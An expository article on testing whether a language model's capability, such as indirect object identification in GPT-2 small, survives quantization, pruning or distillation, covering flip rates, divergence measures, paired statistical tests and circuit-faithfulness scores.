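# Verifying that a capability survived model compression: circuit-faithfulness tests and their limits

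## Compression, capabilities and circuits

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. Engineers apply it mainly to large language models, which are too big for many of the machines people want to run them on. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists quantization, pruning, and distillation as the three most common methods. Quantization lowers the model's numerical precision, pruning removes parts of the model, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate it.

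After a team compresses a model, its average score on the usual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) may barely change, but someone must still decide whether one named capability is intact. A capability here means reliable success on a stated kind of task over a stated range of inputs, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received the drink. The average can hide damage to a single task, so the next step is to test that task directly. A good score still leaves open whether the compressed model reaches its answers the way the original did, and a different method can match the original on the test prompts but give different answers on other inputs. Finding out whether the method changed requires testing the internal components responsible for the capability in both models.

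### What each method does to the weights

Weights are the numbers a network learned in training, and quantization stores them more coarsely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. The usual form, post-training quantization, works on a finished model without retraining it and needs only a small set of sample texts, the calibration data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QDA*, write the rounding of a group of values x to b bits as

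$$Q(x) = s\left(\text{clamp}\left(\text{round}(x/s) + z,\ 0,\ 2^b - 1\right) - z\right)$$

where s, the scale, is the distance between neighbouring storable values, z shifts the grid to cover the right range, and the clamp pulls anything beyond the end of the grid back to its last step. Four bits allow sixteen values. With s = 0.1 and z = 8, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.27 becomes 0.3. No weight inside the grid's range moves by more than half a step, but almost every weight moves, so quantization adds a small error everywhere in the layers it touches. The weights share a scale in groups, often of 128, and one unusually large weight in a group forces either a wide step on the other 127 or a clipped value on itself. Some formats also round the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it runs. The shorthand W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations.

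Methods that improve on plain rounding consider weights together instead of one at a time. GPTQ, one of the most widely used, goes through a layer's weight matrix column by column. *Towards Green AI* (2026) explains that the algorithm rounds a column, calculates the error this causes in the layer's output, and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel that error. An individual weight can therefore end up further from its original value than it would under plain rounding, even though the layer as a whole behaves more like the original. GPTQ measures this similarity on the calibration texts, so it offers no assurance that the layer will behave similarly on inputs that look nothing like them. People accept this risk because the savings are large. Li and colleagues note that the 320-billion-parameter model GLM-5.3-Flash fits on one of Nvidia's GB300 processors with 4-bit weights, instead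 of the two it needs at 8 bits.

Pruning deletes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero regardless of position, while semi-structured pruning follows a fixed pattern, such as two zeros in every four weights. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, call these two forms the most widespread, with SparseGPT and Wanda as the standard methods, and test both with half the model's parameters removed. Structured pruning removes whole components or layers, which speeds the model up more directly but usually loses more accuracy. The damage from pruning is less evenly spread than rounding error, so one component can lose most of what it needs while its neighbour loses almost nothing. Some pruning schemes retrain the model between rounds of pruning to recover accuracy, which also changes the remaining weights.

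Distillation leaves the original model, the teacher, unchanged and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the common training signal, the divergence between the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next word. This kind of loss depends on how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's, not on how the student computes them, though some variants also push the student's intermediate states towards the teacher's. DistilGPT-2 is the example readily available to circuit researchers. According to Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, it has six layers where its teacher, GPT-2 small, has twelve; its makers started it from copies of every other teacher layer and then trained it on ordinary text prediction together with the teacher's probabilities.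 A component in the teacher's tenth layer therefore has no counterpart at the same position in the student, and its function, if it survives, is carried out in a different layer.

Engineers also combine these methods. Von Rad and colleagues describe a common pipeline in which engineers prune a model to a compact student, then train that student with the unpruned original as its teacher.

### The parts of a transformer

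The language models discussed here are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token and its place in the text. Each layer computes something from the current stream and adds the result back in. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes layer i as turning the stream h into h + f(h), so the input to any layer is the starting representation plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

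The components that do the writing are attention heads and MLP layers. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It gives each position so far a weight, gathers information from those with the heaviest weights and writes it at the current position. The query represents the information sought at the current position, the keys represent what is available at each earlier position, and the values are the information the head carries over. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the larger one) reads only the position it is writing to, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out. It can transform the information already there but cannot fetch anything from earlier in the text.

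Most of this work began on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with one MLP and 12 attention heads (144 heads in total). Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write head 6 in layer 9 as head 9.6. Every component adds its output to a shared sum, called the residual stream, so an experimenter can swap one component's contribution without changing the rest of the sum. For the same reason, an error that compression introduces into an early head's output reaches every later component that reads the stream.

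### A task with a known circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The rule is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and a list of 100 first names, all of which the model reads as single tokens, so the answer is always one token long.

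The model's score was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. That percentage compares only the two names. The average probability of the right name was 49%, so the model often gave much of the probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a score of 79.7% for the same model on the same task, presumably because the prompts or the scoring rule differ. Anyone checking a compressed model therefore has to run the original on the same prompts with the same scoring rule, rather than use another paper's figure as the baseline.

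To locate the components responsible, the experimenter needs both the clean prompt above and a corrupted prompt that changes the detail that decides the answer. For example, the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" is "John". Wang and colleagues mostly used a more drastic corruption with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", so that neither of the first two names is the better answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that experiments of this type find only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the names while keeping the sentence pattern shows where the model represents who the people are, while swapping which name is repeated shows where it represents who gets the drink. Neither experiment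 finds the components that handle what both prompts share, such as the grammar that calls for a name at the end.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) breaks down into two prompts and three runs of the model. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt and saves the activations, then runs the clean prompt to get the normal answer. In the third run, the experimenter uses the clean prompt again but replaces the output of one component with its saved output from the corrupted run. If the logit difference drops, that component carried information the answer depends on. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter.

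Wang and colleagues ran the model on prompts in which the roles of the two people were swapped, then inserted the outputs of four of its 144 heads, in layers 7 and 8, into runs on the clean prompts. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one, although the text of the prompt had not changed.

Patching also works in the other direction, and the two directions test different things. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") shows which components the model needs to keep the behaviour. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, breaking A alone ruins the result, but restoring A alone has no effect because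 B is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, restoring A alone works, but breaking A alone has no visible effect because B still works. Patching one component at a time in only one direction will therefore miss parts of some circuits.

Path patching, a refinement introduced by Wang and colleagues, changes what a component sends along one route and leaves its other routes alone. This separates the component's direct effect on the answer from its effect through a later head. Ablation, another refinement, overwrites a component's output with zeros or its average output instead of using the second prompt's activations. Replacing everything outside a circuit at once, by patching or ablation, measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how far the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour.

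### The IOI circuit, head by head

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists the classes in the order information passes through them, with the word of the example prompt at which each class operates.

| Class | Heads | Acts at |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" |
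| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" |

The circuit first detects that "John" has appeared before. Duplicate-token heads do this directly by attending from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads do it indirectly. Previous-token heads have already stored, at the word after the first "John" ("went"), the information that "John" preceded it, and the induction heads use that information to attend from the second "John" to "went". Both duplicate-token and induction heads add a signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.

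S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here "John") move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". These are the four heads from the patching experiment above. Their output carries both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and the position has roughly 2.3 times as much effect on the logit difference. The name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to into the prediction. They copy names quite generally. In a separate check, all three reproduced a given name among their top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name-mover heads make the correct answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss when it is wrong.

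When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-mover heads together, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other late-layer heads, the backup name-movers, changed their behaviour and took over the copying. They suspect this results from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to do without them, but they did not establish the cause. Compression could therefore ruin a name-mover without changing the model's answers. The distinction between name-movers and backups is also less firm than a table suggests. Faumi and Sumanathilaka, for instance, list heads 10.6 and 11.2 as name-movers rather than backups.

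The published circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running normally. In an initial check, the model could still do the task after losing any one MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when all the later ones were removed together. Compression also changes the weights of the MLP layers, which the circuit leaves out.

### The greater-than task

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any valid two-digit ending is above 32. They scored the model by the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones, and it averaged 81.7%. Their corrupted prompts replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01.

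In this circuit, the MLP layers do most of the computation. A few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, because MLP layers cannot read from earlier positions. MLP layers 9, 10 and 11 then raise the probability of later years, while MLP layer 8 contributes mostly through its effect on those three layers. No single neuron in MLP 10 performs the comparison, but the combined output of its ten most important neurons roughly does. Hanna and colleagues also found that when a sentence says the war "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same components and wrongly predicts a year after 1732.

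## What it means for a capability to survive, and what behavioural tests show

An engineer who says that a capability survived compression could mean any of five things. The table gives each claim a short name.

| Claim | What has to match in the original and compressed models |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The share of right answers on a set of test items |
| Same answers | The answer to every item in that set |
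| Close probabilities | The probability of each possible answer, within a small tolerance |
| Same generalization | The answers on the test items and also on new kinds of input |
| Same mechanism | The components that produce the answers, and the role of each |

Only two implications between these claims always hold. If the compressed model generalizes the same way as the original, it also gives the same answers on the test, because generalizing the same way includes answering the test items the same way. If it gives the same answer on every test item, it has the same accuracy.

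### Where the implications fail

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that the individual answers stayed the same. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, call the share of items that the original and compressed models both get right "correctness agreement". If both models score α, each item the compressed model newly gets wrong must be matched by one it newly gets right. The original got only 1 − α of the items wrong, so correctness agreement lies between max(0, 2α − 1) and α. At 60% accuracy it can be anything from 20% to 60%, so two models with the same score might share only a third of their right answers. Two models that score 50% on yes-or-no questions could disagree on every question, as *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out.

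When a compressed model's probabilities are close to the original's, its top answers are usually the same, except where two options are almost level. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) describes a photograph that an image classifier labelled a golden retriever, with probability 0.14 against 0.12 for a cocker spaniel. After conversion to 8-bit numbers, the classifier gave the cocker spaniel 0.16 and the golden retriever 0.12. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves that if the top answer changes, the total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities) is at least half of the original top answer's lead over the runner-up. A total variation of 0.02 on a prompt can therefore overturn a lead of at most 0.04.

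Two models can give the same answers but assign them very different probabilities. The original might give "Mary" a probability of 90%, while the compressed model gives "Mary" 40% and "John" 30%. Both answer "Mary" if they always output the most probable word, but if the output is sampled from these probabilities, the compressed model will be wrong far more often.

A compressed model can match the original on every test item and still behave differently on new kinds of input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a properly nested order, or met neither condition, so a network could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy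 on strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order. One group of networks mostly rejected these strings, another accepted nearly all of them, and a small group classified them by the first bracket alone. The networks were trained separately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often compression causes such a split.

*Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared eight image and text networks with their quantized copies on familiar and altered inputs. The copies disagreed with their originals more often on the altered inputs, and synthetic alterations such as image noise raised the percentage of disagreements by up to 5.28%.

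Finally, two models can behave identically on every input and still work differently. One program can add the numbers from 1 to n one at a time while another computes n(n + 1)/2, and trained networks with equal accuracy can also have different circuits. Whether the same mechanism implies the same answers depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. If every number in the computation matched, the outputs would match too, but compression changes the weights, so the numbers never all match. Circuit researchers mean only that the same components play the same roles, which allows the answers to differ. Suppose every head in the IOI circuit keeps its role in a compressed GPT-2 small, but the name-mover heads raise the score of the correct name by less. The original model gave the correct name only 49% probability on average, so on some prompts another word would become the most likely.

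### What an average leaves out

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions test one capability. A compressed model that fails all 20 and matches the original elsewhere loses at most 2 percentage points. If the questions offer four choices, the model would guess about five of the 20 correctly and lose only about 1.5 points. Many engineers would accept that loss as a normal effect of compression. An entire capability can disappear in this way, as IOI did in DistilGPT-2. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) cites a related case in which quantization destroyed a model's safety training while its accuracy barely changed.

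Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the accuracy score. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong after compression and another 60 go from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, but 12% of the answers have flipped. If most of the losses fall on one kind of question and the gains are scattered, the compressed model has lost something specific, and the gains are just lucky guesses.

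Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. Flips are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but not from one wrong answer to another. Felicio notes that work on the older BERT models had defined a similar rate, "label loyalty", in 2021. Most of the experiments by Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, to copies quantized with six schemes.

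Accuracy changed by no more than 1 point for most combinations of model, scheme and task. But the 4-bit scheme from the Bitsandbytes library flipped 8–16% of the answers on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the library's 8-bit and 4-bit schemes flipped 12–30%. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused almost no flips.

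The close balance between gains and losses is surprising, because changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while randomly changing a wrong answer to a four-choice question makes it right only about a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's top two options. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so small errors from compression change wrong answers more easily. The 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of this model's wrong answers and only 5.0% of its right ones. Usually, somewhat more than a third of changed wrong answers become right, which brings the gains close to the losses.

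Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, has the same weakness. It depends on the average log-probability the model assigns to the words that occur, so gains on some words can offset losses on others and leave the score unchanged.

Compressed copies of the newest models can also score about the same while giving different answers. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and tested it on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and an 8-bit copy 49.5%, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. The 8-bit copy differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0%. These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they are not directly comparable with the flip rates above.

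### How much a flip rate means

Dutta and colleagues describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed. They add that accuracy alone may suffice when the model's intended use closely matches the benchmark. Their evidence that flips matter comes mainly from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues on which GPT-4 graded the models' replies. Under the 4-bit scheme, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of ten, although its MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 point. The 13-billion-parameter model's score, however, rose from 6.52 to 6.81. They attribute such gains to noise in the grading, which could also explain part of the losses.

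Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, where they show that answers can flip without any compression. Running the same command a second time on uncompressed Llama-3.1 8B flipped 1.3% of about 25,000 answers, and changing the serving software or the hardware flipped up to 2.8%. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, which can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

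Kübler and colleagues also compared two 8-bit versions of the model. One flipped 8.7% of the answers and had the same accuracy as the original. The other, which stored and processed the attention data at 8 bits, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain. A rule that rejects any model that flips more than 5% of answers would reject both. Kübler and colleagues conclude that testers should look at the direction of the flips rather than their number.

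That is right for anyone who wants to know whether the model got worse. But the harmless version still flipped three times as many answers as any uncompressed rerun, so its answers changed even though its accuracy stayed the same. A tester who cares about one capability needs both the flip rate, which shows how many answers changed, and the direction of the flips, which shows whether the capability got worse.

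### From divergence to changed decisions

Many compression reports give a divergence between the two models' probabilities instead of a flip rate. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the original's probability of each token v and q for the compressed model's, it is

$$\text{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

averaged over positions in a text. It is zero when the models agree exactly, but it has no natural scale, and a reader cannot tell how many answers a value of 0.1 puts at risk.

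Felicio measured this on 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The nine families of alterations included several quantization and pruning methods, layer removal and random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted how often their top next-token predictions differed across all positions, whether or not either was right. The share of changed tokens was almost the same as the total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.05 therefore means that roughly one token choice in 20 has changed.

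KL divergence is harder to interpret because changed choices grow roughly with its square root, so four times the KL means only about twice as many changed choices. If compression shifts every logit by a small amount, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to the shift, but KL grows with the square of the shift. The same average KL also means fewer changed choices on GSM8K than on ordinary prose, because most GSM8K tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. When Felicio paired copies measured on different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had changed more choices in 10.8% of pairs, while the copy with the lower total variation had changed more in 1.3%. On a single model and text, the figure for KL was only 0.2%. *Accuracy is Not Enough* notes that KL also reacts strongly to probabilities near zero, and extreme low-bit quantization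 produces many of those.

Felicio registered predictions before testing the result on new material. On computer code, the ratio of changed tokens to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, but each of three predictions about KL failed for at least half of the models. On three further models, the ratio stayed within the expected range for 37 of 38 copies made with real compression software, though it fell below one on code for two of the models. The relation looks reliable enough to convert a reported total variation into an expected number of changed tokens.

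Total variation can show that a model's behaviour has changed, but only a test of the capability can show whether it improved or got worse. At the same divergence and nearly the same rate of changed tokens, Gemma-3-4B lost 33.3 points on GSM8K when Felicio pruned its smallest weights, and gained 4.8 points with the Wanda pruning method.

### One model through four converters

Compression often happens inside conversion software, which adapts a trained model to run on a phone or server. Rane converted five public models (four image classifiers and one sentiment classifier) with ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT, following each converter's documented instructions. Rane then compared every decision the converted models made with the original model's decision, using 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences.

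The 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed no decisions, so any change in the 8-bit versions came from quantization. ONNX Runtime's 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet 50 lost 0.15 points of accuracy but changed 4.07% of its decisions. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 others. Those 216 changes, affecting 2.75% of all images, are flips in the sense used here. The remaining changes were from one wrong label to another.

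The choice of calibration data mattered almost as much as quantization itself. When Rane built the same 8-bit version twice, using a different set of 256 calibration images each time, the two versions classified 3.44% of the test images differently. A test result therefore applies only to the compressed file that was tested, and a team that rebuilds the file has to rerun the test. The choice of converter can matter far more. On another classifier, EfficientNet B0, ExecuTorch's 8-bit version changed 17% of the decisions and TensorRT's changed 98%.

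When a converted model kept its accuracy, the decisions that changed were on images the original had classified by a small margin. Rane used this to build a check that takes little compute. It uses the 200 images with the smallest margins from a separate pool of 2,000, and flags a converted model if its decision changes on any of them. The check flagged all 40 image-model conversions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full test, and none of the exact conversions. LiteRT's version of ResNet 50 changed decisions on 51 of the 200 low-margin images but only 10 of 200 random ones. Rane had also predicted that the changed images would have small margins for every converter, but in the two models that quantization damaged badly, confident decisions changed too. These were mostly image classifiers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models, but the same test design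 works for both.

### Building a test for one capability

The tester first writes down the task and the range of inputs. For indirect object identification (IOI), the inputs might be English sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The original model has to do well over that range, because an input it already fails cannot reveal a loss from compression.

Minimal pairs are matched prompts with different right answers, like the clean and corrupted prompts about Mary and John. They guard against shortcuts because the tester counts a pair as passed only if the model gets both prompts right. A model that always names the first person mentioned gets half of the IOI prompts right but passes no pairs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall that shortcuts worked on popular datasets for judging whether one sentence follows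 from another, where models could do well after seeing only one of the two sentences.

The test also needs templates that neither the circuit researchers nor the compression software have used, since a test that resembles GPTQ's calibration texts, for example, would overstate how well the compressed model performs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives good examples of changes that should make no difference to a model that has really learned the task. It changes the language of the names in IOI and, in a task about whether an item's price lies within a range, replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Such changes lowered accuracy even without compression, so the tester has to run both the original and compressed models on every new template to avoid attributing the original model's weaknesses to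 compression.

The test items should get harder in steps, for instance by adding sentences between the names and the answer or by introducing a third person. Compression first overturns answers with small margins, so a test made only of easy items can miss damage that would be obvious on slightly harder ones. The test should find the difficulty level at which each model begins to fail. The tester should also record the logit difference on every item. If it drops from 3.5 to 1 while all the answers stay right, the capability has weakened, and the model may fail on a slightly harder prompt.

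Using low-margin items like Rane's makes the test more sensitive, provided the tester chooses them from the original's outputs alone. Kübler and colleagues use a similar method for tasks with written answers. They ran the original ten times with some randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Dropping those nearly halves the number of questions and removes few of the flips. But testing only fragile items overestimates how often a user will meet a failure, so estimating that rate requires a second set that resembles real use.

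The results also need to be broken down by type of item. Kamal and Talbert (2025), in *Downsized and Compromised?*, applied statistical tests to small quantized and pruned networks, overall and by demographic group, and found significant shifts that did not show up in accuracy or a standard fairness measure. An IOI test could group items by template or by the language of the names.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

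Because both models answer the same items, the comparison should be paired. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the flips. Let b be the number of items only the original gets right, and c the number only the compressed model gets right. If compression did no harm on balance, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

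If compression turns 60 correct answers wrong and 60 wrong answers correct, there is no sign of harm, since a fair coin has a probability of about 0.54 of giving 60 or more heads in 120 tosses. With 75 losses and 45 gains, the matching probability, for 75 or more heads, is about 0.004. If those changes took accuracy on 1,000 items from 80% to 77%, a tester who treated the two scores as separate samples would get a probability of about 0.05 and might dismiss a real loss. Using the paired method on about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model.

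A test with 20 items will rarely find significant harm, so finding none doesn't prove that the capability survived. To support a claim of survival, the tester sets an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest loss acceptable in use, and then checks that the whole confidence interval for the change lies inside it. Rane set the margin at 1 point in either direction before the main runs. ONNX Runtime's ResNet 50 passed, with an interval from −0.51 to +0.22 points. ONNX Runtime's version of DeiT tiny, another image classifier, failed because its interval ran from −1.31 to −0.32 points, even though its average loss of 0.80 points was within the margin.

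Flips make this standard harder to meet. When gains and losses balance, the standard error of the change in accuracy is the square root of the flip rate divided by the number of items. With a 12% flip rate and 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.1 points and the 95% interval is about ±2.1 points. The invented model with 60 flips each way would therefore fail a 1-point margin despite scoring the same as the original. The test would need about 4,600 items for the model to pass.

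Sometimes the compressed model makes no errors at all. The highest failure rate p that remains plausible at the 95% level then solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

which is close to 3/n for large n. No failures in 300 items gives an upper limit of about 1%. Getting the limit down to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 items without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent draws from the inputs that matter. Three hundred prompts made by putting 20 pairs of names into each of 15 templates may fall well short of that. If the model tends to pass or fail a whole template at once, the tester really has about 15 observations, and the upper limit is 18%.

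### The argument for looking inside

A team that has done all this knows a good deal about how the model behaves on the inputs it sampled. The argument for also testing the circuit has three premises: any behavioural test covers only a sample of the possible inputs, people will use the model on inputs unlike that sample, and the model's mechanism constrains what it does on them. If all three are true, finding out whether the mechanism survived gives the team information about inputs it never tried. Lee and colleagues make a general argument of this kind, writing that two models may behave identically while one relies on sound computation and the other on a brittle shortcut.

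Behavioural tests can only sample a capability. The capability of interest here is working out who received something in any ordinary English sentence, and nobody can list all such sentences. Wang and colleagues' 15 templates and 100 names allow 148,500 IOI prompts, before varying the places and objects. A tester could run all of these, but they would still be only a sample of the sentences that matter. Huang and colleagues likewise write that behavioural testing usually cannot be comprehensive, because natural language allows so many combinations.

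Whether a model receives inputs unlike those in its test sample depends on the product. A model that reads one field of a fixed form will mostly see inputs like those in its test, whereas a general assistant receives whatever people type. The results from Hu and colleagues suggest that a quantized model is more likely to behave differently from its original on inputs outside the sample.

The evidence that mechanism constrains behaviour on new inputs is mixed. In support, Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model would answer unfamiliar versions of five tasks correctly. They first located where the model represents the key intermediate step of each task. For each new prompt, they copied that part of the model's activations into runs on familiar prompts. If those runs then gave the model's answer to the new prompt, they predicted that the answer was correct. On the unfamiliar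 inputs, this method predicted correctness better than the model's own confidence did, and better than internal signals chosen without regard to their causal role. It improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84% on a standard measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues gives evidence both for and against circuit testing. Some networks had attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Networks that showed this pattern on familiar strings usually rejected the new, badly nested strings, so their internals did predict behaviour on new inputs. But when the researchers removed such heads, they found that some had been working against the nesting rule. A more serious problem for circuit testing is that the effect of removing a head on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with the effect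 on new ones. The networks that judged new strings by the first bracket also pose a problem, because they did not follow that rule on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit left over from early training stays suppressed until the network receives an unfamiliar input, and a circuit test on familiar prompts could easily miss it.

Lee and colleagues accept that much current interpretability work is not yet reliable enough to serve as evaluation. They want its claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. One failure they cite involves a feature for refusing requests. Researchers found it in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

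### The objection from better testing

A sceptic can accept that behavioural tests only sample possible inputs, and that users will go beyond the inputs tested, yet still see no reason to examine the model's internals. Researchers who can describe the new inputs that worry them can write test items of that kind, and the results will bear directly on whether the capability survived, without a theory of how the model works internally. Circuit tests provide no evidence about inputs that researchers can't describe, because they too depend on running prompts. A circuit measured on IOI sentences usually reflects a narrower sample than a good behavioural test does.

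The objection is stronger for compressed models because the original model is still available for comparison. The team can run both models on real user prompts and look at the cases where they disagree, without knowing the right answers in advance. This closes much of the gap between testing and actual use that the argument for looking inside depends on. The comparison would miss errors that both models share, but compression did not cause those errors.

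The sceptic can also ask why a changed mechanism should count as damage. If the compressed model uses a different mechanism but gives the same answers on every input it will ever receive, users have lost nothing, and a circuit test that rejects it has raised a false alarm. Circuit analysis also takes time and skill that the team could use for thousands of extra test items.

This objection succeeds for a narrow and stable use. It is weaker where the team cannot sample the inputs that matter, because they are very rare, someone will design them to make the model fail, or the model has no users yet and existing prompts do not represent its future use. For failures that happen once in 100,000 prompts, bounding the rate from a test with zero failures takes more items than most teams can write, so any real information from the mechanism would be valuable.

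The dispute therefore depends on how strongly mechanism constrains behaviour on untested inputs. Circuit measurements on familiar prompts must predict what the compressed model does on unfamiliar ones, and must do so better than additional behavioural tests that take the same effort. The experiments described above support this only indirectly, because Huang and colleagues predicted the answers of models that nobody had compressed for the purpose, and the bracket networks were tiny and separately trained. A more direct experiment would start with many compressed copies of one model that all pass the same targeted test. The researchers would measure the circuit in each copy on familiar prompts, then check whether those measurements identify the copies that fail on new kinds of input.

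## How the faithfulness of a circuit is measured

To find out whether a circuit survived compression, researchers run the same faithfulness test on the original and compressed models. The test itself involves only one model at a time. For GPT-2 small and indirect object identification (IOI), it has four steps:

1. The experimenter chooses pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a metric, usually the logit difference. Both prompts in a pair need the same number of tokens, because the experiment swaps activations position by position.
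2. The experimenter uses some of these pairs to find a circuit, or takes one from an earlier paper.
3. The experimenter runs the model on the remaining clean prompts and replaces the output of every component outside the circuit. For patching faithfulness, the replacements come from the corrupted prompts.
4. The experimenter compares the resulting logit difference with the whole model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts.

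Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduce a software library called CircuitKIT that automates these steps. They write the comparison as

$$F = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

"Clean" and "corrupted" are the whole model's average scores on the two kinds of prompt, and "circuit" is the average score from step 3. F is 1 if the circuit alone scores the same as the whole model does on clean prompts, and 0 if it scores the same as the whole model does on corrupted prompts.

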